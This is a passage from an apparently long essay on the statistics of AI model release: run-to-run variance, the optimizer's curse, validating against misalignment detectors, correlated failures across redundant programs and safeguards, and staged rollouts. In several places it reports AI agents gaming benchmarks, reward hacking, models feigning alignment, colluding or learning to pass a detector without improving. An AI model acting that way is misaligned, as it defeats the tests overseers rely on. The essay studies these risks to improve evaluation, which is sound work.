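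It is less clear how much this helps a developer of AI models. The direct equivalent would be to train many models and run them all at once, which costs far more than releasing one. Stability also concerns changes to the data, but runs of one recipe differ noticeably even on the same data. A method can therefore be stable in this sense for any fixed seed and still give very different results with different seeds.

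Measuring how much a recipe's results vary requires running it repeatedly. *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, a talk by OpenAI researcher Kalai, proposes doing this in simulation. The developer would build many artificial worlds, each with its own training data and definition of failure, run the whole recipe in each, and let the simulation play out. A recipe that never fails in many such worlds would probably not fail in another drawn from the same distribution. This inference applies to reality only if reality is a plausible draw from that distribution, which is hard to establish. Ruling out a failure probability above 1% would also take 299 worlds without a failure, by the formula for clean runs, and each world would need a full training run.

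### Testing a finished model

Being able to discard a bad model changes which recipe is best. Suppose the developer has a test that catches Y's flaw 90% of the time and never rejects a sound model. If they retrain until a model passes, the probability that it has the flaw is

0.01 × 0.1 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.1%.

Y's 95% CVaR for 1,000 deployments falls from 200 failures to about 20, while X's is about 30, so Y is now the better recipe even for this cautious developer. Testing doesn't improve X, because every run gives the same failure rate. If the test is good enough, variation between runs is useful because the developer can keep the good runs.

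Most tests give a score rather than a pass or fail, so we often choose the option with the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that we should expect the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The highest estimate usually has an error in its favor. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will then be 0.85 on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that with 30 options it will be about 2.

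The disappointment is smaller if the options' true values differ. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give these figures for three options with equally spaced true values.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Suppose a developer trains ten models that each fail 1% of the time, tests each on its own 1,000 prompts and picks the one with the fewest failures. On average, the chosen model will have failed only about 5.5 times in testing, so a developer who relies on that result will expect little more than half the failures that customers will see. Every customer gets the same model, so more deployments don't average this error out.

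(The sample-risk premium is a different thing. The optimiser's curse is a gap between an estimate and the truth, whereas the premium is a difference between two true risks.)

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what we knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule. If true failure rates and test errors both roughly follow bell curves, the adjusted rate is

prior average + w × (measured rate − prior average), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²),

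where τ is the standard deviation of true failure rates between runs and s is that of the test's error. Suppose runs average 1% with a τ of 0.3 percentage points. A model that failed on 0.5% of 1,000 prompts has an adjusted rate of 0.76%. Another that failed on 0.6% of 10,000 prompts has an adjusted rate of 0.64%, because a longer test leaves less room for luck. The developer should release the second model, although its measured rate is worse. If all models take equally long tests, the adjustment lowers expectations but leaves the ranking alone.

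*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) evaluated a method of this kind at Meta. The method reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. For AI models, the difficulty is estimating τ, which requires many runs of the same recipe. No such adjustment helps with a flaw that the test prompts never trigger.

### Retraining until the test is passed

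The case for retraining until a model passes comes from *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum. It imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, 10% of which lead to a model with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of these good models and fails 90% of the bad ones. If the developer tries random ideas until a model passes, then by Bayes' rule

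P(good | pass) = 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

If the developer instead trains a model to pass the test, the model may learn to pass without becoming better, and then the chance that it is good stays near 10%. The post concludes that developers should keep such a test for checking finished models and never train against it. That looks right for these numbers, though the advantage depends on the quality of the test. If only 1% of models are good and they are just twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being good.

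A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that using the test in training may improve the models themselves. In the post's example, 18% of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six runs on average to get a model that passes, which then has a 50% chance of being good. Training against the test would be better if it raised the share of good models above 50%, even if the test was useless afterwards. Whether it would is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs from test to test.

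Retraining changes which flaws remain, even without training against the test. Suppose 79% of runs produce a sound model, 20% produce one with an obvious flaw that the test catches 95% of the time, and 1% produce one with a hidden flaw that the test never catches. All sound models pass, so the probability of passing is 0.79 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.81.

| | Before the test | After passing |
|---|---|---|
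| Sound | 79% | 97.5% |
| Obvious flaw | 20% | 1.2% |
| Hidden flaw | 1% | 1.2% |

The test is worth using because it cuts the chance of any flaw from 21% to 2.5%. But the hidden flaw is now slightly more likely, and it accounts for half of the remaining risk, up from a twenty-first. With a worse recipe, where only 9% of runs are sound and 90% have the obvious flaw, a model that passes the test has about a 7% chance of the hidden flaw, up from 1% before the test. There is still one model with the hidden flaw for every nine sound models, but the test has removed most of the models with the obvious flaw.

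In these calculations, the number of attempts the developer needed doesn't matter, because the runs are independent and their probabilities are known. A comment on the original post points out that the attempts are probably correlated, since either many of the ideas work or hardly any do. If so, failed attempts make it less likely that the model that finally passes is sound. Suppose the recipe is equally likely to be good, with 80% of runs sound, or poor, with 1% sound. The test passes every sound model and 5% of flawed ones.

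| First pass on attempt | Chance that the model is sound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 5 | 19% |

By the fifth attempt, the developer can be almost certain that the recipe is poor, so the model that passed is probably a flawed one that the test failed to catch. A customer who learns only that the model passed would be far too confident in it. Developers who report test results should therefore also report how many models they trained and discarded.

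Repeating a noisy test on the same model is worse still. If a flawed model has an independent 5% chance of passing each time, it has a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 tries. Anthropic (2026) saw AI agents attempt something similar when it had them search for ways to fix problems such as vulnerability to jailbreaks. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark. Anthropic excluded the 2.4% of cases with cheating. It also held back some benchmarks, so the scores the agents tried to improve were not the only evidence that a method worked.

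### What cancels in a comparison

Comparing two models is often easier than measuring either one. Suppose each model's score has an error with variance s², and let ρ here be the correlation between these two errors. The variance of the difference between the scores is

s² + s² − 2ρs² = 2s²(1 − ρ).

If the developer tests each model on different prompts, ρ is 0 and the variance is 2s². If both models take the same test, an unusually hard set of prompts lowers both scores, and much of the error cancels in the difference. With a ρ of 0.8, testing both models on the same 1,000 prompts is as informative about the difference as testing each on a separate set of 5,000.

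The same applies to luck in training, if it affects both recipes in the same way. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) trained an AI system to set taxes in a simulated economy, with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 random seeds for both versions. The correlation between the paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.052. Treating the 44 runs as independent gave an interval from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018, so that analysis couldn't establish whether the basic income raised or lowered inequality.

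Sharma warns that pairing makes the comparison less precise if the correlation is negative. For language models, pairing may not help, since sharing part of a seed didn't make Chang and colleagues' runs any more alike. Using the same prompts seems safer than using the same seeds.

What doesn't cancel is a bias that favours one model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, give a formula for how often a test picks the wrong candidate. Let Δ be the better model's true advantage, b the bias of the test, m the number of test cases and σ the standard deviation of the difference in a single case. Then

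P(wrong choice) = Φ(−√m × (Δ + b) / σ).

Suppose the better model is more accurate by 1 percentage point, σ is 0.316 (as when the models disagree on about a tenth of the cases), and a biased test favours the worse model by 2 points.

| Test cases | Wrong choice, unbiased test | Wrong choice, biased test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

When a biased test points to the wrong answer, more data make the developer more certain of it. The results don't reveal the problem, because the scores are consistent and the margin of error shrinks as expected. Errors shared by both runs make this worse, because they cancel out in the comparison and make the biased result look more precise. A second test exposes the problem only if it doesn't have the same bias. If both tests rely on the same AI judge, and that judge favours models similar to itself, they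 will give the same wrong answer.

A bias that affects both models' scores equally cancels out in a comparison, so the developer still picks the better model. But the comparison doesn't show whether either model is good enough to release. If both have a flaw that none of the prompts trigger, the difference between their scores is the same as if neither had it.

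## Using several models or safeguards

Testing can't rule out a hidden flaw, but a developer can avoid relying on a single training run for every deployment. They can divide the deployments among several models, or have several models or safeguards handle each case. Dividing the deployments doesn't change the expected number of failures, so it only helps if many failures at once are especially harmful.

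### Splitting deployments across training runs

Suppose each training run has an independent 10% chance of a flaw that makes every copy of its model fail, and models without the flaw never fail. A developer with 1,000 deployments can use one model for all of them, or train five models and use each for 200. Either way, the expected number of failures is 100. With five models, the chance that all 1,000 deployments fail drops from 10% to 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But the chance that at least one model is flawed, and at least 200 deployments fail, rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

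| Chance of at least | One model | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| 200 failures | 10% | 41% |
| 400 failures | 10% | 8.1% |
| 600 failures | 10% | 0.86% |
| 800 failures | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 failures | 10% | 0.001% |

The effective number of deployments rises from one to five, and the standard deviation of the total falls from 300 failures to 134. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. Let h(s) be the harm when a share s of the deployments fails, with h(0) = 0. If harm grows faster than the number of failures, its curve lies below the straight line from 0 to h(1), so h(s) ≤ s × h(1). Taking the expected value of both sides gives

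expected harm with five models ≤ 0.1 × h(1),

and the right-hand side is the expected harm with one model. If harm is proportional to the square of the share, splitting lowers the expected harm by 72%.

The inequality reverses if harm grows more slowly than the number of failures. This may be true of bad publicity, since the first few failures can cause most of the damage. If harm is proportional to the square root of the share of cases that fail, splitting roughly doubles the expected harm.

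Splitting the work among several models is worst when one flawed model is enough for disaster. If a flawed agent leaks a database that every agent can read, 200 copies do as much damage as 1,000. Using five models instead of one therefore doesn't reduce the damage, but it raises the chance of a leak from 10% to 41%.

Using even more models can reverse the result again. The chance that at least a fifth of the deployments fail is 26% with ten models, 13% with 20 and 2.5% with 50, because the share that fails settles near 10%. Splitting deployments across many models therefore suits a developer who can tolerate a tenth of them failing, but it makes disaster almost certain for one who can't.

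These figures also depend on each of the five models being as safe as the single one would have been. If the testing budget is fixed, each model gets a fifth of it, and a flaw is more likely to go unnoticed.

### Flaws in the recipe

Runs of the same recipe share its data and code, so their flaws are probably not independent. Suppose that 4 of the 10 percentage points come from a flaw in the recipe that affects every run. If the recipe is sound, each run has an independent 6.25% chance of a flaw, which keeps the overall chance at 10%. With m models, the chance that everything fails is

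0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625ᵐ.

The chance that every model is flawed is 10% with one model, 4.4% with two and 4.0% with five. It can't fall below 4%, so a second run provides nearly all the protection against total failure that this recipe allows. The correlation between the flaws of two runs is 0.375, so five models reduce the variance in the share that are flawed only as much as two independent models would.

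Taking the second model from a different recipe helps more. If the two recipes' flaws are independent, both models fail with probability 1%, compared with 4.4% for two models from the same recipe. In practice, different recipes often use overlapping data, and models from different developers also share errors, so the true probability is probably between 1% and 4.4%.

### Two programs for the same case

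Splitting gives each case to one model. A developer can instead give the same case to two models or safeguards, so that harm occurs only if both fail. Engineers have studied this arrangement since the 1970s as N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system compares or combines their outputs.

If two programs each fail on 1% of cases independently, both fail on one case in 10,000. Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 why this is usually too optimistic, even if the teams never communicate. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on case x, which measures how difficult the case is. For a given case, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over cases gives

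P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure rate. The two programs fail independently overall only if every case is equally difficult.

For example, if no program fails on the easiest 90% of cases, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on each of the rest, then each program fails on 1% of cases overall. But both programs fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or one in 1,000, which is ten times the rate expected if their failures were independent. The calculation is the same as for a hidden failure rate, except that the common factor is the difficulty of the case rather than the luck of training.

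Littlewood and Miller extended the result to programs written by different methods, for which different cases may be difficult. With methods A and B, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative. If a tenth of cases are hard for A and a different tenth are hard for B, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same formula to one AI system that writes a program and another that checks it.

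Mixing methods also has a more modest guarantee. The average of (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, so

E[θ_A × θ_B] ≤ ½E[θ_A²] + ½E[θ_B²].

The chance that both programs in a mixed pair fail is therefore no higher than the average of the chances for an all-A pair and an all-B pair. This makes mixing a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which method is better. If A is clearly better, two A programs may still fail together less often than a mixed pair.

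### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether a simplified missile-defence system should launch an interceptor. They barred the students from discussing the work with each other, required each program to pass 200 tests, and then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

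The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The paper's test statistic implies that there would have been only about 126 such inputs if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, some students forgot that the angle at the middle point can be 180 degrees as well as 0 when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't think an unclear specification caused the shared faults, because they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. All the shared faults in their preliminary analysis occurred at both universities.

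Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They thought the programming process had been too casual, the task too small and the acceptance test too weak. They also pointed to their own study of six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. Their critics' study did not report how often its programs failed together. Knight and Leveson also argued that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. A later NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of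 the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The reply is convincing on independence, but it doesn't settle how much a better process would help. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment in which better training and more stable specifications greatly reduced shared failures. Knight and Leveson also didn't claim that using several programs is useless. In their experiment, one program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while a majority of three programs failed on 0.004%. That is a large improvement, though not enough for an aircraft system that should fail less than once in a billion hours.

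### Repeating the experiment with AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same task to 69 combinations of AI coding agent, model and programming language. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. When the 48 programs were run on a million random inputs, 27 never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

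Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake occurred in all three programming languages and with several agents, so changing the language or the agent did not reliably prevent it.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group decide by majority, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of this improvement came from outvoting a single program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Voting helped much less against shared flaws. The published figures imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A randomly chosen program had a 38% chance of having this shared fault, and a group of three still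 had a 31% chance of containing at least two programs with it.

Voting works this way in general. If each program fails on a case with probability θ, a majority of three fails with probability

3θ² − 2θ³.

This is far below θ when θ is small, but above it when θ exceeds one half. Voting therefore makes the result worse on cases that most programs get wrong.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) also found limited gains in a broader study. They collected programs for 224 problems from twelve models and counted a problem as solved only if the program passed every test. Majority votes among five programs raised the share solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if programs failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the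 expected gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

Almeida and colleagues found a case in which programs from different sources tended to fail on very different tests. They compared old human programs from an online contest with programs from 14 language models. In one task, about 43% of the human programs failed on each of 3,725 tests, but only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models did. They then selected human and AI programs with an average failure rate of one in 10,000 and formed pairs that fail only if both members fail. A pair of human programs failed 168 times less often than a single program, and a pair with one human and one AI program failed 6,342 times less often. If the failures had been independent, the factor would have been 10,000, and some of the other mixed pools exceeded that.

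These results show that Littlewood and Miller's better-than-independent case can occur, but they are weak evidence that a developer can rely on it. The researchers warn that estimates for highly reliable programs can depend on a single remaining type of fault. In another task, with a failure rate of one in 100,000, a mixed pair failed only 407 times less often than a single program. If the failures had been independent, the pair would have failed 100,000 times less often.

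### Ensembles of reward models

Developers have tried the same approach during training. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers use its scores to train a language model. If the reward model has a flaw, such as overrating answers written as lists, the language model learns to exploit it, which is called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models might prevent this, since all of them would have to overrate the same answer.

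In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors compared ensembles of reward models from separate pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and differed only in later training. Both kinds worked better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles worked best. This fits Chang and colleagues' later finding that separate pretraining runs produce more distinct weaknesses. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors.

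In follow-up work in 2024, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues reduced the computation that ensembles need by averaging the parameters of several reward models into one model. The averaged models must share the same pretraining, so this method loses the variety in pretraining that had helped most in Eisenstein's experiments.

Training also makes shared errors more important than their average frequency suggests, because the language model is rewarded for finding answers that score too highly, not tested on random ones. As the ensemble cancels the errors of individual members, the errors left for the language model to exploit are the ones the members share.

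### Safeguards with the same weaknesses

Safeguards on a finished model have a similar problem when someone is trying to defeat them. Suppose again that a tenth of cases are hard, and that each of two safeguards misses 10% of those, so each fails on 1% of all cases. On random cases, both fail one time in 1,000. An attacker who knows which cases are hard gets past both one time in 100, and has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 different attempts.

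A safeguard may also be worst at catching the errors of the model it protects. Ghanem considers AI systems that write software, review it and test it, and suggests measuring this weakness with the ratio

miss rate on the model's own flaws / miss rate on flaws from elsewhere.

If a coding model puts a flaw into 1% of its programs and the reviewer misses 10% of flaws from other sources, we would expect 0.1% of programs to contain an undetected flaw. But if the reviewer misses 40% of the coding model's flaws, the true figure is 0.4%, four times as high. Ghanem notes that nobody has yet directly measured whether systems in all three roles fail together.

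Tools that check code by fixed rules don't learn from the same data as the coding model, so they are less likely to miss the same flaws. But each tool detects only certain kinds of flaw, and none can check whether the specification itself is right. A human reviewer can question the specification, though Ghanem warns that people who read the AI's verdict before forming their own view may adopt its mistakes.

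The same concern applies to alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as intended. Many developers hope to combine several imperfect techniques, so that one works when another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates the appeal with ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they always fail together.

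Dung and Mai examined seven techniques and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people, from another AI system or from a supervisor weaker than the model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity behind a behaviour. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a task into parts for AI systems, and a new system learns from the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

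| Condition | Techniques it could defeat |
|---|---|
| The model generalises dangerously from its alignment training | 6 of 7 |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4, unclear for 1 |
| The model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned | 4 |
| Training on a narrow task makes the model misbehave widely | 4 |
| Judging work isn't much easier than doing it | 4 |
| AI systems collude | 3, unclear for 1 |
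| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | 2, unclear for 1 |

The three feedback techniques are cheap and fit current practice, but they share five of these conditions, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering share only one condition, dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in the table, but both are expensive, and developers may choose not to use them.

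This analysis helps to spot overlaps, but it can't provide a correlation. It counts a condition as a weakness if the chance of failure is non-negligible, whether that chance is 1% or 90%. The ratings are also judgements, and they aren't always consistent. For example, the table lists no problems with deception or collusion for iterated amplification, but the text describes it as possibly prone to both.

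Even so, one shared cause of failure can matter more than the number of techniques. If dangerous generalisation has a 4% chance of occurring and would defeat six of the techniques, no combination of those six can bring the chance of failure below 4%. The same calculation applies to a flaw in the recipe.

### When everyone picks the best model

A single developer can choose to pay for several different models, but separate customers may all choose the same one even when they would be better off with different ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that this "algorithmic monoculture" can make everyone's decisions worse, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives and nothing unexpected happens.

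They studied hiring, and a small example shows how the effect arises. Two employers each hire one of three applicants, two of whom are good and one bad. The employers choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each can rank the applicants using either its own human assessor or an algorithm. An assessor ranks the bad applicant first 30% of the time, second 20% and last 50%. The algorithm never ranks the bad applicant first, but ranks them second 64% of the time and last 36%. The two assessors make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both employers the same ranking.

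An employer hiring alone should use the algorithm, because the algorithm's first choice is always a good applicant. The table shows one employer's chance of hiring the bad applicant when both employers are hiring.

| | The other uses an assessor | The other uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This employer uses an assessor | 29% | 35% |
| This employer uses the algorithm | 11% | 32% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each employer, whatever the other does. But if both use it, each has a 32% chance of a bad hire, compared with 29% if both had used their own assessors. This is because whoever chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice, who is often a bad hire, and an independent assessor might have noticed that.

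If a better algorithm ranked the bad applicant second less than 58% of the time, both employers would be better off using it than using their assessors. Monoculture is therefore harmful only if the gain in accuracy is too small to make up for the loss of independent judgement.

In the example, the two employers make the fewest bad hires on average, 0.46, when one uses the algorithm and the other uses an assessor. The average is 0.58 if both use assessors and 0.64 if both use the algorithm. A company that filled both jobs itself would use one of each. Two separate employers won't settle on this arrangement, because the one using the assessor could lower its chance of a bad hire from 35% to 32% by switching to the algorithm.

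## Releasing in stages

A developer who uses one model everywhere can still release it to a few customers first and watch what happens. The correlation that makes the total so variable also makes early deployments informative. If every copy has the same flaw, one early failure is a warning about all later deployments.

### What a pilot can reveal

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a flaw that makes each deployment fail with probability 1%, and that no deployment fails without the flaw. If the developer releases the model for 100,000 deployments at once, there is a 10% chance of about 1,000 failures, and the expected total is 100.

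Suppose the developer instead starts with a pilot of 300 deployments and cancels the release if any of them fails. A flawed model gets through the pilot with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. By Bayes' rule,

P(flaw | no failures) = (0.1 × 0.049) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.049) ≈ 0.5%.

The chance of about 1,000 failures therefore falls from 10% to about 0.5%, and the expected total falls to about 5.

If a model's deployments instead each fail independently with a known probability of 0.1%, the expected total is again 100 failures, but a pilot is useless because its result can't help predict later failures. Chance alone produces a failure in 26% of pilots of this size. The correlation in the first example is only 0.009, yet it is enough for the pilot to prevent about 95% of the expected failures.

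### How large the pilot should be

A larger pilot catches more flaws but exposes more customers to a flawed model. If a flawed model fails in each deployment with probability q, a pilot of n followed by the remaining N − n deployments leads to

qn + (1 − q)ⁿ × q(N − n)

failures on average. The table gives the n that makes this smallest.

| Failure rate q of a flawed model | Best pilot for 100,000 deployments | Best pilot for 1,000,000 |
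|---|---|---|
| 1% | 690 | 920 |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| 0.01% | 22,000 | 46,000 |

The failure rate affects these pilot sizes much more than the size of the release does. The probability that the model has a flaw doesn't affect them, because piloting a sound model has no downside in this example. That probability would matter if the pilot delayed something useful.

Developers rarely know q, which is a reason to use several stages. If all 99,700 remaining deployments follow a clean pilot of 300, a flawed model can cause up to 122 further failures on average, with the maximum at a q of about 1 in 300. Suppose instead that each stage multiplies the total number of deployments by ten. If the first n deployments are clean, the next stage adds 9n more. The expected number of failures in that stage, including the chance that it never goes ahead, is 9nq(1 − q)ⁿ, which is below 9/e, or about 3.3,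 for any q.

The theory of trial size began with medicine. In a model that Theodore Colton published in 1963, a fixed number of patients, N, will eventually need one of two treatments. A trial gives each treatment to n patients, and the other N − 2n then get whichever did better. If our initial uncertainty about the difference between the treatments follows a bell curve centred on zero, the best n satisfies

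4n² + 6cn = cN,

where c is the number of patients per treatment at which chance in the trial has as much variance as our initial uncertainty. With a c of 100, the best trial includes about 860 of 10,000 patients or 3,000 of 100,000. For large N, its size grows with the square root of N, and it never includes more than a third of the patients.

In practice, nobody knows N. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (2017) treats it as random, for example because a highly competitive new drug may replace both treatments. AI developers replace their models often, so their N may be much smaller than you would expect from their number of customers, which is a reason for a smaller pilot. The value of information also falls as a release proceeds. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) explains that the same test results are worth less near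 the end of a trial, when few patients are left to benefit, than at the start.

Another approach requires no initial probabilities. *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (2015) examines how large a trial must be to keep the expected loss from choosing the worse treatment below a tolerance ε, whatever the true success rates are. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) recommends that clinical researchers base ε on how far from the best choice they are willing to be. For a tolerance of one percentage point, about 145 patients per treatment are enough.

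That standard is too lax for a large release. A pilot of 145 would miss the 1% flaw about 23% of the time. A tolerance of one percentage point also allows 1,000 extra failures in 100,000 deployments, which is the disaster the pilot was meant to prevent.

These calculations also treat a failure in the pilot as no worse than a later one, even though pilot customers take a risk mainly for the benefit of others. *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2011) addresses the same conflict in choosing doses by adding the expected harm to the current patient and the next one. The weight on the next patient reflects how much the trial's designers value information for future patients. A developer who recruits informed volunteers could reasonably choose a higher weight than one who picks customers at random.

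### Keeping the choice reversible

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop wild land when its value in its natural state is uncertain. Development is hard to undo, but someone who preserves the land can still develop it later. They showed that if better information is coming, comparing today's expected values makes development look too attractive, because the comparison ignores the value of being able to act on that information.

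The same is true of a release. Suppose the benefits of all 100,000 deployments are worth as much as avoiding 200 failures. Releasing the model at once is then worth +200 without the flaw and −800 with it. The average is +100, which is better than the 0 from never releasing it. But if the developer could first learn whether the model has the flaw, they would gain 200 in the 90% of cases without it and lose nothing in the rest, for an average of 180. The pilot of 300 averages about 176.

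This reasoning depends on being able to stop, but not on risk aversion, since the example only uses expected values. A developer that runs every copy of a model on its own servers can switch them all off, while one that has published the model's parameters can't recall them. Even if a developer can easily withdraw a release, it may not be able to undo the harm already done.

### What a clean record proves

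If n independent trials produce no failures, we can rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it approximates the limit that applies to training runs with no failures. A pilot of 300 independent trials with no failures rules out failure rates above about 1% at the same confidence level.

This doesn't mean the model has a 95% chance of being that good, because that chance also depends on how likely a flaw was before the pilot. The clean pilot lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 0.5%, or from 50% to 4.7%.

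The rule also fails when trials share conditions. Suppose the flaw causes failures only in one week out of ten, when an outside service behaves unusually, and 10% of that week's deployments fail. The average failure rate is still 1%. A pilot of 300 deployments without a failure is then stronger or weaker evidence depending on how the developer spreads the deployments over time.

| Pilot of 300 deployments | Chance of a flaw after no failures |
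|---|---|
| All in one week | 9.1% |
| 30 a week for 10 weeks | 3.9% |
| 10 a week for 30 weeks | 1.5% |
| Each in a different week | 0.5% |

A pilot in a single week is almost worthless, however large it is, because it samples the conditions only once.

Engineers who assess safety-critical software often can't justify a precise prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs the assessor can defend, and then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the lowest probability of future operation without failure across all priors consistent with those beliefs.

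Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the model has no flaw but won't say how often a flaw would cause failures. After a clean pilot of 300, the chance that the remaining 99,700 deployments all succeed could still be as low as 90.2%. The worst case is a flaw that affects about 6 deployments in 100,000, which the pilot would almost certainly miss but which would probably cause a failure later. The pilot is therefore practically uninformative when even one failure is unacceptable, as with the software that shuts down a reactor.

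The result is much better for a developer who can tolerate a few failures. The expected number of further failures is at most 13, whatever the flaw's failure rate, and is highest for a flaw that affects about one deployment in 290. If the developer knew the rate was 1%, the expected number would be about 5.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to tests that may not be independent. Even mild doubt about independence can matter. In the example with unusual weeks, suppose the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the pilot's 300 deployments are independent and a 10% chance that they all depend on one week's conditions. The chance of a flaw after a clean pilot is then 1.5% instead of 0.5%, and no number of further deployments in that week could bring it below about 1%.

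### Certifying a policy under dependence

*StreamLTT* (Xu and Lu, November 2026) presents a method for drawing conclusions from dependent records. It starts from Learn-then-Test, an existing method in which a developer lists some operating policies in advance, such as different confidence levels above which a system acts without asking a person. The developer tests each policy against a limit on its average loss, such as 10%, and corrects for the number of policies tested. The developer can then use any policy that passes.

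The standard method assumes that each policy has one fixed risk and that losses are independent. Xu and Lu replace the fixed risk with the average predictable risk,

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N,

where pₙ is the expected loss in round n given everything known just before that round. The actual loss differs from pₙ only by something nobody could have predicted from the record so far. These surprises average zero at every step, even if the losses themselves are strongly dependent, so the observed average R can't easily stray far from the average predictable risk. If R is below the limit α and no loss can exceed B, a valid p-value for the claim that the policy is too risky is

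exp(−2N(α − R)² / B²).

A small p-value certifies the policy. The formula holds for any N and any dependence, but it is very weak when failures are rare. Certifying a single policy this way at a limit of 1% and 95% confidence takes about 15,000 rounds without a failure, compared with about 300 under the rule of three.

Xu and Lu therefore also offer a version that adapts to the variance of the losses. It assumes that the developer's estimates of each pₙ become accurate and that the variance stabilizes, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of a long record. They compared both versions with existing methods on seven datasets covering energy use, traffic and temperature, with seven kinds of error for each. The tests allowed a 10% chance of certifying any policy that was too risky.

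| | Gap between the limit and the riskiest certified policy | Certified a policy that was too risky |
|---|---|---|
| StreamLTT, adaptive | 0.9 points | 9.0% |
| StreamLTT, any N | 1.2 points | 0.01% |

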